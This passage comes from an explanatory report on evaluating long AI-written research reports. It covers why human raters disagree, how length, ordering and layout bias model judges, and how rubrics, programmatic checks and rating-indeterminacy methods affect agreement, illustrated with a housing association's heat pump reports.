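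| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Inattention | Raters fail easy hidden tests or finish too quickly to have read the reports |
| Reports too similar | Raters often call ties or report low confidence, and they agree much more on pairs that clearly differ |
| Unclear instructions | Raters' written reasons show that they answered different questions, and agreement on the same pairs rises after rewording |
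| Unequal expertise | Less expert raters change their minds when they see relevant evidence |
| Different needs | Raters notice the same features but value them differently, and they agree more when they know who the report is for |

**Inattention** probably explains little of the disagreement that Lv's team found, given the hidden tests. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which analyses how people read before stating a preference, also offers evidence against inattention as a cause. Raters who disagreed with each other read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and covered about the same share of the words (57% against 58%). Careless raters would probably have read faster or skipped more, so the slower reading fits better with a difficult choice.

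**Similar reports** clearly matter. Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for different groups of systems, based on the experts' final ranking:

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between model and experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One high, one middling and one low | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The highest and the lowest | 73.1% | 83.7% |

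The same experts and the same model look far more reliable when the systems they compare differ widely in quality. On other benchmarks for research reports, raw agreement between raters ranges from 68% to 84%, but a benchmark may have a higher figure simply because it compared systems that differed more or handled ties more generously.

**Unclear instructions** are harder to identify because researchers often change the wording and the material together. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked five people which prompts counted as questions needing a long answer. The researchers then refined the definition and tested it on new, deliberately harder prompts. Agreement fell from 0.65 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa but more stable when one answer dominates. Because the prompts were harder, the fall doesn't show that the new definition was worse.

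Clear instructions don't guarantee agreement either. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that raters comparing stories had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.070, with raw agreement barely above 50%. In a survey afterwards, all seven raters gave the clarity of the instructions 4 or 5 out of 5, and four reported no fatigue, according to *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (People can, of course, find an instruction perfectly clear and still interpret it differently.)

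Hwang's experts switched to the model judge's view more often on questions near their field than on questions they had written themselves. Unequal expertise may explain this, since people who know a topic less well have more to learn from the judge's reasoning.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* attributes its low alpha mainly to raters' different needs, or at least different tastes. One rater preferred stories by reasoning models in 70% to 80% of comparisons on most qualities, while another preferred them in only 36.7% of comparisons overall. Some raters' overall choices mainly followed their ratings of engagement and authenticity, while others weighed many qualities. Raters did agree on a pair where one story was clearly better.

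One weakness of this evidence is that raters may decide which story they like and then adjust their other ratings to fit, which is known as the *halo effect*. Their ratings would then appear to explain a choice they had made for some other reason. Repeating some comparisons would show whether each rater's preferences were at least stable.

For the heat pump reports, the association could test whether raters disagree because they have readers with different needs in mind. It might ask half the raters which report would better help the finance director approve a budget, and the other half which would better help a tenant prepare for the installation. If agreement rises within each half, the original question was probably too vague about who the report should help.

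### What raters mean by "comprehensive"

Suppose the first heat pump report covers 12 topics in a paragraph each, including noise, planning permission and maintenance. The second covers only five topics but shows how running costs change with the electricity price. One rater might call the first more comprehensive because it leaves out less, while another might choose the second because it explains more.

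Written definitions of completeness often include both breadth and depth. Lv and colleagues asked their raters to look for coverage of the relevant parts of a topic "at appropriate depth", but didn't explain how to compare a broader report with a deeper one. Their guidelines rank completeness below relevance and usefulness, which helps raters when those qualities conflict, but not when breadth conflicts with depth.

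*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an expert's choice between two answers about why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The first gave a hormonal cause and an environmental cause. The second explained in detail a single theory involving tension in the scalp. The expert chose the first because it was broader, but added that both had missed the genetic cause. A reader who wanted to understand one mechanism might have preferred the second.

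The researchers hired 13 experts in seven fields, who made 260 judgements on pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. The answers averaged only about 100 words, so experts can disagree even about short texts.

Xu and colleagues also analysed 50 written explanations from their experts and 50 from crowd workers in an earlier study. Ease of understanding was the most common decisive factor in both groups. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowd workers'. Crowd workers cited conciseness and specific details more often than experts did, and these are easier to judge without knowing the subject. The two groups were asked different questions about different models' answers, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference.

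#### Is length a virtue or a cost?

More comprehensive reports are usually longer, so raters who value completeness will often seem to value length. In Xu and colleagues' data, experts preferred the longer answer 68% of the time. But in another set of comparisons, between answers by people and by a model, the shorter answer was more coherent 62% of the time.

LFQA-HP-1M is a much larger collection, with 1.3 million preferences between pairs of long answers to about 300,000 questions. Most come from votes on Reddit and the Stack Exchange forums. A later comment counts as the preferred answer if it has a higher score than an earlier one. Using votes makes the collection easy to build, but vote totals combine many readers' opinions and don't show how much those readers disagreed.

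Jahan and colleagues used programs to score each answer in a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine qualities. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict which answer in each pair people had preferred.

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
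| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Completeness and conciseness both have positive weights, which suggests that people want an answer to cover everything without wasting words. Oddly, relevance has a negative weight. Jahan and colleagues suggest that very detailed answers score well on relevance but readers dislike them. A simpler explanation is that relevance overlaps with coherence and completeness. When measures overlap, this kind of model can give one of them a negative weight even if people like the quality it measures. The model predicted the preferred answer only 68% of the time, so the nine scores miss much of what readers care about.

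On the same sample, GPT-4o disagreed with the human preference 419 times. It chose the longer answer in 248 of these cases (59%), a modest preference for longer answers.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels of quality by changing its instructions. The better version was almost always longer. They later took 300 comparisons that lawyers had already made, kept the "excellent" text and rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one. The same lawyers preferred the excellent text 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% of the time after it.

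If length helps a text as much as it hurts its shorter rival, length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent texts' original lead. Raters who call a report "better" may therefore largely be preferring a fuller one. The lawyers weren't necessarily fooled by length, since the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

### Nine raters who almost always agreed

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a very different result. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967 and was never below 0.939.

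The texts probably explain much of this. They averaged 130 characters, shorter than many single sentences in the heat pump report, and raters of such short texts rarely have to weigh breadth against depth. The texts were generated by a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, which would get many questions plainly wrong. Two-fifths of the questions tested factual knowledge or mathematics, where raters can often check an answer against a known solution.

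The paper's other agreement figure, an *intraclass correlation* of 0.996, describes the average score of all nine raters. Averages are more reliable than individual scores, so this figure can be high even when individual raters disagree. If a single rater's reliability were only 0.43, the average of nine would still reach 0.87. Here, though, 0.996 for the average implies about 0.965 for one rater, so the individual raters did give very similar scores.

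Such close agreement is still surprising, especially because a fifth of the questions were writing tasks. The paper doesn't say who the nine raters were or how they prepared, so a shared answer key or joint training might have contributed to the agreement. The result is no reason to expect similar agreement on long reports.

Agreement also doesn't prove that raters are right. In the same study, the model judge LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in all three attempts for 97.3% of answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the human averages.

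### Scores, choices or separate questions

In the simplest rating design, raters give each report an *absolute score*, such as 7 out of 10. They can rate a report without comparing it to another, but they use scales differently, so one person's 6 may mean the same as another's 8. A *pairwise choice* avoids this problem because the rater only has to say which of two reports is better.

Yang and colleagues compared pairwise choice with rubric scoring. For each of 30 legal tasks, some of the 51 lawyers chose between texts in pairs, and others awarded or deducted points using a rubric written by legal experts. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the three intended levels of quality.

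| Measure | Pairwise choice | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| How often one lawyer's judgement favoured the better text | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Pairwise choice was better and faster. The correlation of 0.91 is high mainly because it pools the pairwise choices of about 17 lawyers per task. If each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the better text, a majority of 17 would choose it about 93% of the time. An evaluator who asks only one lawyer should expect 66.9%.

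The test also somewhat favoured pairwise choice. The better texts were longer, and a lawyer choosing quickly may be more swayed by length than one working through a rubric. The rubrics may also have been poor at separating these texts, and a different rubric might do much better. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, the better and worse texts earned the same points.

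Evaluators must also decide whether to allow ties. Lv and colleagues banned them because raters in a pilot study had often used them for borderline pairs, which became the least reliable part of the data. This is reasonable when the aim is to train a model on clear preferences, but a forced choice hides the difference between a strong preference and a guess. If the housing association only wants to know whether either report would be good enough, a tie is a useful answer.

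A pairwise choice doesn't show what was wrong with the losing report, so raters need separate questions about each quality. In Hwang and colleagues' study, near-experts' overall preferences revealed little about coverage. The model's coverage score matched those preferences on just 25.0% of pairs, which would have made the score look useless on its own, but it matched the same raters' coverage ratings on 58.3%.

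Different qualities may also need to be rated at different levels of detail. *CQA-Eval* (2025) had medical experts rate answers to clinical questions either as a whole or in finer detail. The figures are for Randolph's kappa, which assumes that every rating is equally likely by chance.

| Quality | Whole answer | Finer detail |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |

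A likely reason is that raters can often check whether a sentence is correct on its own, but they need the question and the rest of the answer to judge whether it is relevant. Agreement on whether the answer communicated risks was low whether raters judged single sentences or whole answers, so neither method suits every quality.

Xu and colleagues recommended in 2023 that evaluators ask about qualities such as completeness and ease of understanding instead of asking for a single overall score. Splitting "comprehensive" into narrower questions would probably help too. For the heat pump reports, the association could name the intended reader and ask raters what that reader needs that the report leaves out, which topics need more explanation, and which passages they would cut. Two raters might then disagree about which report is better overall but agree that the first lacks a cost calculation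 and the second doesn't mention noise.

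## Using model judges and rubrics to score quality

Human raters are slow and expensive, so a developer who wants to score hundreds of reports usually uses a model judge. The developer then has to choose what the judge produces, what information it is given and how many texts it evaluates at once.

A *holistic* judge gives the whole text one score, such as 7 out of 10. This is quick, but the housing association can't learn from a 7 what is wrong with its report. The judge can instead score a few dimensions, such as depth and readability, or check many specific criteria, such as whether the report gives an installation cost per home. A writer can see from specific criteria what to fix, but someone has to decide how much each criterion counts, and the total leaves out any quality that no criterion covers.

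The judge may also receive a *reference*, such as an expert's report on the same question. A reference supplies knowledge the judge may lack, but a judge that follows it too closely may mark down a good report for taking a different approach.

A model judge can score texts one at a time, choose between two, or rank several. Scoring 100 reports individually takes 100 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. Comparisons also require the judge to read at least two long texts at once, and the order of the texts can affect its choice.

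### LongJudgeBench

Chen and colleagues tested several of these designs on LongJudgeBench, the collection of long texts from the length comparison in the first section. The benchmark, released in June 2026, has 1,944 test instances, with texts that average about 9,250 tokens. There were eight judges from seven models, because one model was tested both with and without extended reasoning. Each judge worked with the task alone, with a rubric added and, where references existed, with a reference added and with both added.

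For most tasks, accuracy means the share of text pairs that the judge ranked in the same order as the human raters did. The best combination, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a reference, scored 67.4%. The 32 combinations averaged 56.4%, and only 12 exceeded 60%. The table shows the eight judges' average accuracy on each task.

| Task | Task alone | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research reports, Chinese, plain text | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
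| Deep research reports, Chinese and English, with layout | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| Clinical reviews, insight | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| Checking the final answer of a long analysis | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |

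A rubric raised the judge's accuracy by 16 points on the plain-text research reports but lowered it by almost 9 points on the content of surveys. The judge had the best overall average with a reference, mostly because of the last row, where the reference is the correct answer and the judge no longer has to solve the problem itself. On the five rows about reports, surveys and reviews, a reference raised average accuracy only from 52.2% to 54.1%, while a rubric raised it to 55.5%. Giving the judge both was slightly worse than giving it a reference alone.

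Chen and colleagues describe 56.4% as only slightly above the 50% that random choices would achieve. That baseline suits the creative writing task, where people had a clear preference in every pair, but not most of the other tasks. When a judge scores reports one at a time, it may give two of them the same score, which counts as an error unless the human scores are also tied. If human scores never tied, a judge that picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would be right 45% of the time.

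An average over all these tasks can't show how far above chance the judges are. On the research reports with layout, GPT-4o-mini matched the human order in only 35.4% of pairs when given just the task, but its Kendall's tau of 0.29 means that it put more pairs in the right order than in the wrong one. Many of the remaining pairs were therefore probably ties, so the low accuracy doesn't show that it did worse than guessing. On the final-answer task, the accuracy expected from guessing depends on how many of the answers are correct. Failed judgements also counted as wrong, for example when the input was too long or the judge refused to assess a question about criminal law.

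It is unrealistic to expect model judges to agree with experts 100% of the time. The experts who scored the plain-text research reports agreed with one another 68.4% of the time, and model judges with a rubric matched the experts' average 70.8% of the time. An average is easier to match than a single expert, but the judges may already be close to the human level on this task.

Longer texts were harder to judge in some tasks but not in others. Chen and colleagues sorted the texts in each task into four equal groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges without rubrics or references. Accuracy generally fell with length on the reports with layout, the surveys and the final-answer task. On the plain-text reports, accuracy was higher in the second-shortest group than in the shortest or longest. Some judges did better on longer stories, and the clinical reviews showed no clear pattern.

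### Errors caused by coverage, order and layout

Qwen3-Max, the model judge with the best result in LongJudgeBench, gave 9.26 to the 12,000-token chemistry answer described in the first section, while people gave it 5.87. The answer barely addressed the question, but it looked thorough because it explained one simulation program's commands at length and also covered a second program.

In another case, a user asked how Anthropic had implemented Streamable HTTP, a new feature for sending data between programs. The answer ran to about 14,000 tokens but mainly described an older way of streaming text from Anthropic's models. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the answer 8.85, against a human score of 5.37. A judge could make a similar mistake with a heat pump report if the association asked about units for single homes and the report described a shared system for a whole estate. A sensible safeguard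 is to have the judge quote the passages that answer the user's main question before it gives a score.

The order of the texts also affects the judges' choices. Chen and colleagues showed the judges each pair of creative texts twice, swapping the order the second time. The judges contradicted themselves on 10.6% to 78.7% of pairs by choosing the text in the same position both times. On clinical reviews, the range was 21.1% to 55.6%.

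A judge that always contradicts itself is right exactly half the time, since one of its two choices must be correct. It is therefore possible to work out how often each judge was right on the pairs where its choice stayed the same:

| Judge | Choice changed with order | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when choice stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 59.1% | 61% |
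| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 58.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge but not the most accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually changed its choice when the order was reversed, but the choices it kept were the most accurate of the five judges'. An evaluator who runs both orders and records a tie whenever the choice changes would get few decisive verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but those verdicts would be fairly good.

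Formatting alone, even blank lines, can change a model judge's verdict. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, altered the spacing and indentation of texts without changing any words. On two of the three benchmarks where they tried both, these changes disrupted judges more than paraphrasing did. Most of the tests used only about ten texts each, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but converting all reports to one plain format before judging is a simple precaution.

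### Writing and scoring a rubric

A rubric can direct the judge's attention to what matters. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with 101 research tasks and 2,593 criteria, which took people more than 2,800 hours to build. For each task, one person drafted the request and its criteria, a second reviewed them and a third made final changes. The paper calls these people experts, but most were not specialists in the topic. They had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew.

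Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, mark mandatory criteria, and smaller ones mark optional criteria. Negative weights penalise faults such as irrelevant material. A model judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and the score is

score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of the positive weights

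Here is how this could work for the heat pump report:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an installation cost per home | +5 | 1 | 5 |
| Shows how savings change with the electricity price | +4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Says what to do about poorly insulated homes | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Compares the noise with the local limit | +2 | 1 | 2 |
| Relies on one manufacturer's figures throughout | −3 | 1 | −3 |

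The score is 6/14, or 0.43. If partially satisfied criteria earned no points, it would be 4/14, or 0.29. Evaluators should report the mandatory criteria separately, because a report that scores 0.60 may have failed one of them or may only lack optional details.

Google's Gemini Deep Research scored highest of the three systems tested in 2025, with 67.7% when partial credit was given and 61.5% without it. Longer reports from Gemini and OpenAI tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (0.24 to 0.28). Some of that correlation is legitimate, since a longer report has room to satisfy more criteria.

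Sharma and colleagues also tested how the wording of the criteria affected agreement between model judges and people. Adding short examples, such as the name of a relevant policy, raised agreement by about 1 to 4 points. Having a model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, probably because the new wording changed their meaning or emphasis.

A vague criterion for the heat pump report would be:

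> The report discusses running costs in sufficient depth.

Two judges could read the same paragraph and disagree about what is "sufficient". A more usable version would be:

> The report gives the electricity price, in pence per kilowatt-hour, above which a heat pump would cost a tenant more to run than a gas boiler. Saying only that savings "depend on energy prices" does not meet this criterion.

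This version names one piece of information and settles a likely borderline case, but the judge can't tell from it whether the price in the report is right.

#### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics on a much larger scale. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it has 5,000 medical scenarios and about 48,000 criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one positive or negative points. GPT-4.1 then decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

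Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 grader's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that repeating the test on a sample of the data gave 0.707.

These figures cover only the 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, not the thousands of specific ones. In Borgohain and Mariathas's own analysis, physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. That implies 77.5% agreement, which is above the earlier range, so the two analyses probably measured agreement differently. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and kappa is only about 0.36.

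Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement and found that differences in the physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Criteria requiring a value judgement produced more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording and length measures they tested explained, together, only about 1% of the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. So an evaluator who has already made the criteria clear may gain more by telling the judge about the housing association's budget and homes than by rewording the criteria again.

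#### The judge still matters

Two judges can also apply the same rubric differently. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 expert-written criteria to reports by three deep research systems. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. OpenAI's reports averaged 62.0% with Claude and 77.1% with Gemini, so scores from different judges are not comparable. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but the top system's lead over the second was statistically significant only with Claude.

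The judges disagreed on about 28% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% for criteria that asked for lists or detail. A rubric therefore seems to work least well for criteria that depend heavily on expert judgement.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a separate request for each criterion, so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the next. For the heat pump report, at about 8,000 tokens, checking 100 criteria this way means processing the report 100 times, or about 800,000 tokens. Putting all the criteria in one request uses far fewer tokens, but the verdicts can change between identical runs. When Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for *FinResearchBench II*, 9% of verdicts changed at least once in three runs.

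### Letting models write the criteria

Luan and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of experts. They collected reports by ten systems on each of 104 financial questions, and models used the reports to write 14,450 yes-or-no criteria. Three model judges then applied every criterion to all ten reports on its question. Luan and colleagues kept a criterion only if the judges agreed about every report, which left 3,687. They also removed any criterion that all ten reports passed or all ten failed, which left 2,600, or 18% of the original list.

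The last filter widened the gap between the best and worst systems from 26 to 36 percentage points, because 1,056 of the 1,087 criteria it removed were ones that every report passed. The ranking didn't change. On the final list, the system Kimi passed 58.6% of the criteria and Perplexity passed 22.2%.

The figure emphasised in the paper, 98.67% agreement between the three model judges and three financial analysts, covers only the items on which the models were unanimous and the analysts were too. Across all 4,052 items, the two groups' majority verdicts matched 90.42% of the time. On the 1,185 items where at least one group was split, they matched only about 70% of the time.

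On average, a model and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of items, while two analysts agreed on 81.1%. But requiring judges to be unanimous favours criteria that are easy to apply, so a question such as whether the forecast is plausible is likely to be dropped. Like a pooled list of facts, the criteria may also omit anything that all ten reports missed. An expert could fill both gaps by adding a short list of criteria.

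### Turning criteria into programs

Some criteria don't need a model judge. A short program can check whether the heat pump report's summary is under 300 words, whether its links work, or whether the payback period equals the cost divided by the yearly saving. Programs also give the same result every time.

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) had three models turn broad criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, into Python programs, sometimes with access to tools for analysing text. Each model wrote three versions, and the study measured how often the programs picked the better of two texts.

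| Texts | Pairs | Written rubric, applied by a Qwen model | Best of nine programs | GPT-5.5 without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 255 | 52% | 53% | 64% |
| General answers | 300 | 62% | 75% | 79% |
| Arguments | 94 | 76% | 91% | 90% |

The fastest programs ran about 190 times as fast as the Qwen judge, but the programs' accuracy is less impressive. Picking the best of nine after seeing the results overstates the accuracy to expect from a program chosen beforehand, and on medical answers even the best one had accuracy close to chance.

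The written rubric was also a weak baseline, because the Qwen model judged only whether a text met each broad criterion. On the arguments, a smaller Qwen model that scored each criterion from 1 to 10 was right 90% of the time, almost as often as the best program.

Programs like these are easy to game, as Dhole and colleagues acknowledge. One program for scoring arguments treats terms such as "because", "therefore" and "according to" as signs of reasoning or evidence. A writer could add these terms without improving the argument. Programs are therefore best used to check exact requirements, while a model judge or a person assesses the reasoning.

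### When finer criteria help

Han and colleagues tested whether more detailed criteria make scores more accurate, using DEER, the benchmark whose citation checker appeared earlier. Two experts rated each of 45 reports, and five model judges scored the same reports with increasingly detailed instructions. The judges began with an overall score, then received broad dimensions, then 101 specific items, and finally expert guidance on each task.

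| Instructions | Correlation with experts | Pairs ordered as experts ordered them | Agreement between judges (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Adding dimensions | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| Adding 101 items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Adding expert guidance | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |

Adding the 101 items lowered the correlation with experts from 0.66 to 0.64. With only 45 reports, such a small drop is weak evidence that finer criteria do harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Agreement between judges fell one step earlier, when they received the broad dimensions.

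Expert guidance made a much clearer difference, raising the correlation to 0.73 and alpha from 0.33 to 0.55. One specialist wrote the guidance for each task and another reviewed it. The guidance lists what an adequate report on that question should contain, in statements a judge can check. The 101 items, by contrast, are the same for every report, whatever its subject.

The running-costs criterion shows why guidance could help. Suppose gas costs 8p per kilowatt-hour, the boiler turns 90% of it into useful heat, and a heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Then a heat pump is cheaper to run if electricity costs less than 3 × 8 ÷ 0.9, or about 27p per kilowatt-hour. If the report gives this threshold as 24p, a judge with only the criterion would probably accept it, because the report gives a price. Guidance could state the correct figure and explain that 24p means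 the writer forgot the heat the boiler wastes.

#### The case for yes-or-no checks

DEER's judges scored every item from 1 to 10, so its results aren't evidence against yes-or-no criteria. Many researchers prefer yes-or-no criteria because judges apply them more consistently. In the ResearchRubrics tests, agreement between model judges and people, measured by macro-F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

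Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more informative. However, part of the difference between using two and three verdicts is automatic, because random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. Merging "partly" with "not at all" also hides every disagreement between those two verdicts, including those that matter to a reader.

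Studies that compare yes-or-no verdicts with longer scales have a similar problem. Dev and colleagues found judges steadier when deciding whether a response was harmful than when scoring student essays from 1 to 6. But the tasks differed as well as the scales, and the essay test required an exact match, so even small differences counted against the judges. Their essay scores were off by an average of only 0.23 to 0.48 points.

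Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on chatbot conversations and found that its agreement with the reference labels depended heavily on how agreement was measured. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four qualities with ordered levels. On those four, it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. On a version of kappa that penalises near misses less, agreement was higher for naturalness, one of the four, than for factual accuracy (0.72 versus 0.64).

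For broad qualities, yes-or-no verdicts can be less accurate than scores. Dhole and colleagues asked three models to judge arguments on qualities such as clarity and credibility, using either yes-or-no verdicts or scores from 1 to 10. The scores were more accurate with all three models, by 4 to 26 points. The yes-or-no verdicts produced many ties, which counted as errors, because two arguments can both get a "yes" for clarity even when one is clearer.

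A larger scoring scale can make model judges agree less with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that agreement was highest on a scale of 0 to 5 and lower on scales such as 0 to 100. On the 0 to 5 scale, a panel of models had a reliability of 0.97 when judging whether sentences had similar meanings but only 0.57 when judging the quality of summaries, although human panels were reliable on both.

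Yes-or-no checks therefore suit criteria with a clear boundary, such as whether the heat pump report gives an installation cost. A short scale with a description of each level suits matters of degree, such as how clearly the report explains the options. Neither will work well if the judge lacks the knowledge to recognise a good answer. The evaluator should then have experts write guidance for the task before adding more criteria.

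People and models may also need different formats. The lawyers in the previous section recovered the intended ranking of legal texts better by choosing between pairs than by scoring with a rubric. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites research in which giving an overall score was harder for models than scoring specific criteria, but easier for people. The paper's own tests on students' answers are encouraging for specific criteria, since replacing one human rater with a model did not lower agreement within the group on 91 of 103 criteria.

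#### What the total rewards

A total score can be misleading even when the individual judgements behind it are reliable. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) compares essays by Korean students and by language models using 16 criteria. The models' average total was 18.35 points higher, mainly because of formal features and organisation. The students had the highest or joint-highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing, but readers agreed only weakly about those qualities.

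Dropping criteria that raters disagree about, as the filter in FinResearchBench II would, may therefore favour texts that are correct only in form. Keeping those criteria makes the total noisier. For the heat pump report, one solution is to publish separate scores for clear-cut requirements and quality of analysis, so that ten easy passes on layout can't outweigh a recommendation that doesn't follow from the figures.

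## Testing a model judge when there is no single right rating

Before the housing association lets a model judge score its reports, it needs evidence that the judge's scores resemble people's. The usual test is to collect several human ratings of each text, treat the most common one as correct, and count how often the judge gives the same rating. This works well when the other ratings are mistakes, but raters may also disagree because they have different needs or because the question is vague. In those cases, keeping only the most common rating discards information a reader may want.

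Suppose ten people read four heat pump reports and say whether each covers running costs in enough depth. Two model judges then answer the same question ten times per report.

| Report | People saying yes | Judge A's yes answers | Judge B's yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each judge's most common answer matches the majority of raters on all four reports, but only Judge A's answers are split in close to the same proportions as the raters'. If the association wants to revise every report that at least 30% of readers would find too thin, it would choose reports 2, 3 and 4 based on the human ratings. It would choose the same three based on Judge A's answers, but only report 4 based on Judge B's.

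Evaluators often run a judge only once per text. Judge B then scores higher on the usual test, because its answer would match the majority every time, while Judge A's would match it 75% of the time on average. A better statistic here is the average squared difference between the judge's share of yes answers and the raters' share, which is 0.005 for A and 0.065 for B.

A judge's answers can vary without reflecting human disagreement, though. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that model judges score the same text inconsistently across repeated runs. Judge A's variation is useful only because it is greatest on the reports people disagree about.

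### Letting raters choose every reasonable answer

Even the split among raters can mislead, because most rating forms allow only one answer. A rater may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable for report 2, since it has enough depth for a tenant but too little for a finance director. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Under *forced choice*, the rater has to pick one answer anyway. With a *response set*, the rater instead selects every answer that could reasonably apply.

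Their model separates three influences on the ratings that an evaluator sees: real differences in which answers people find reasonable, the effect of forcing a choice, and plain error. Suppose that 40% of raters accept only "yes", 30% accept only "no" and 30% accept both. Under forced choice,

share choosing yes = share accepting only yes + share accepting both × chance that they pick yes

If raters who accept both pick "yes" half the time, the share of "yes" ratings is 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 55%. If everyone also ticks the wrong box 10% of the time, the share falls to 54%.

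Suppose a model judge has the same mix of views as the human raters but always picks "no" when both answers seem reasonable. It will answer "yes" only 40% of the time. The usual test would count a disagreement because most humans answer "yes" and the judge mostly answers "no", although the two differ only in how they break ties.

An evaluator can't tell from forced choices how many raters would accept both answers. A 55% share of "yes" would also arise if nobody accepted both and raters split 55 to 45. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if every combination of reasonable answers has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding a "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

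#### How much worse the chosen judge can be

The final version of the study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The researchers used various measures of agreement with people to pick the best judge, then tested how well it could decide which outputs to filter out and estimate how many had a property such as toxicity. Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

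That is the worst case. On one task, which tests whether a sentence follows from another, Cohen's kappa picked the judge that was also best at estimating how common a property was. Some forced-choice statistics also did better than others. The best was usually the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the human ratings to the judge's:

Σ human share × log(human share ÷ judge's share)

This measure heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives an answer many people choose. It is infinite for Judge B on report 2, because 40% of people said "no" and the judge never did. To keep it finite in practice, an evaluator has to add a small amount to every share.

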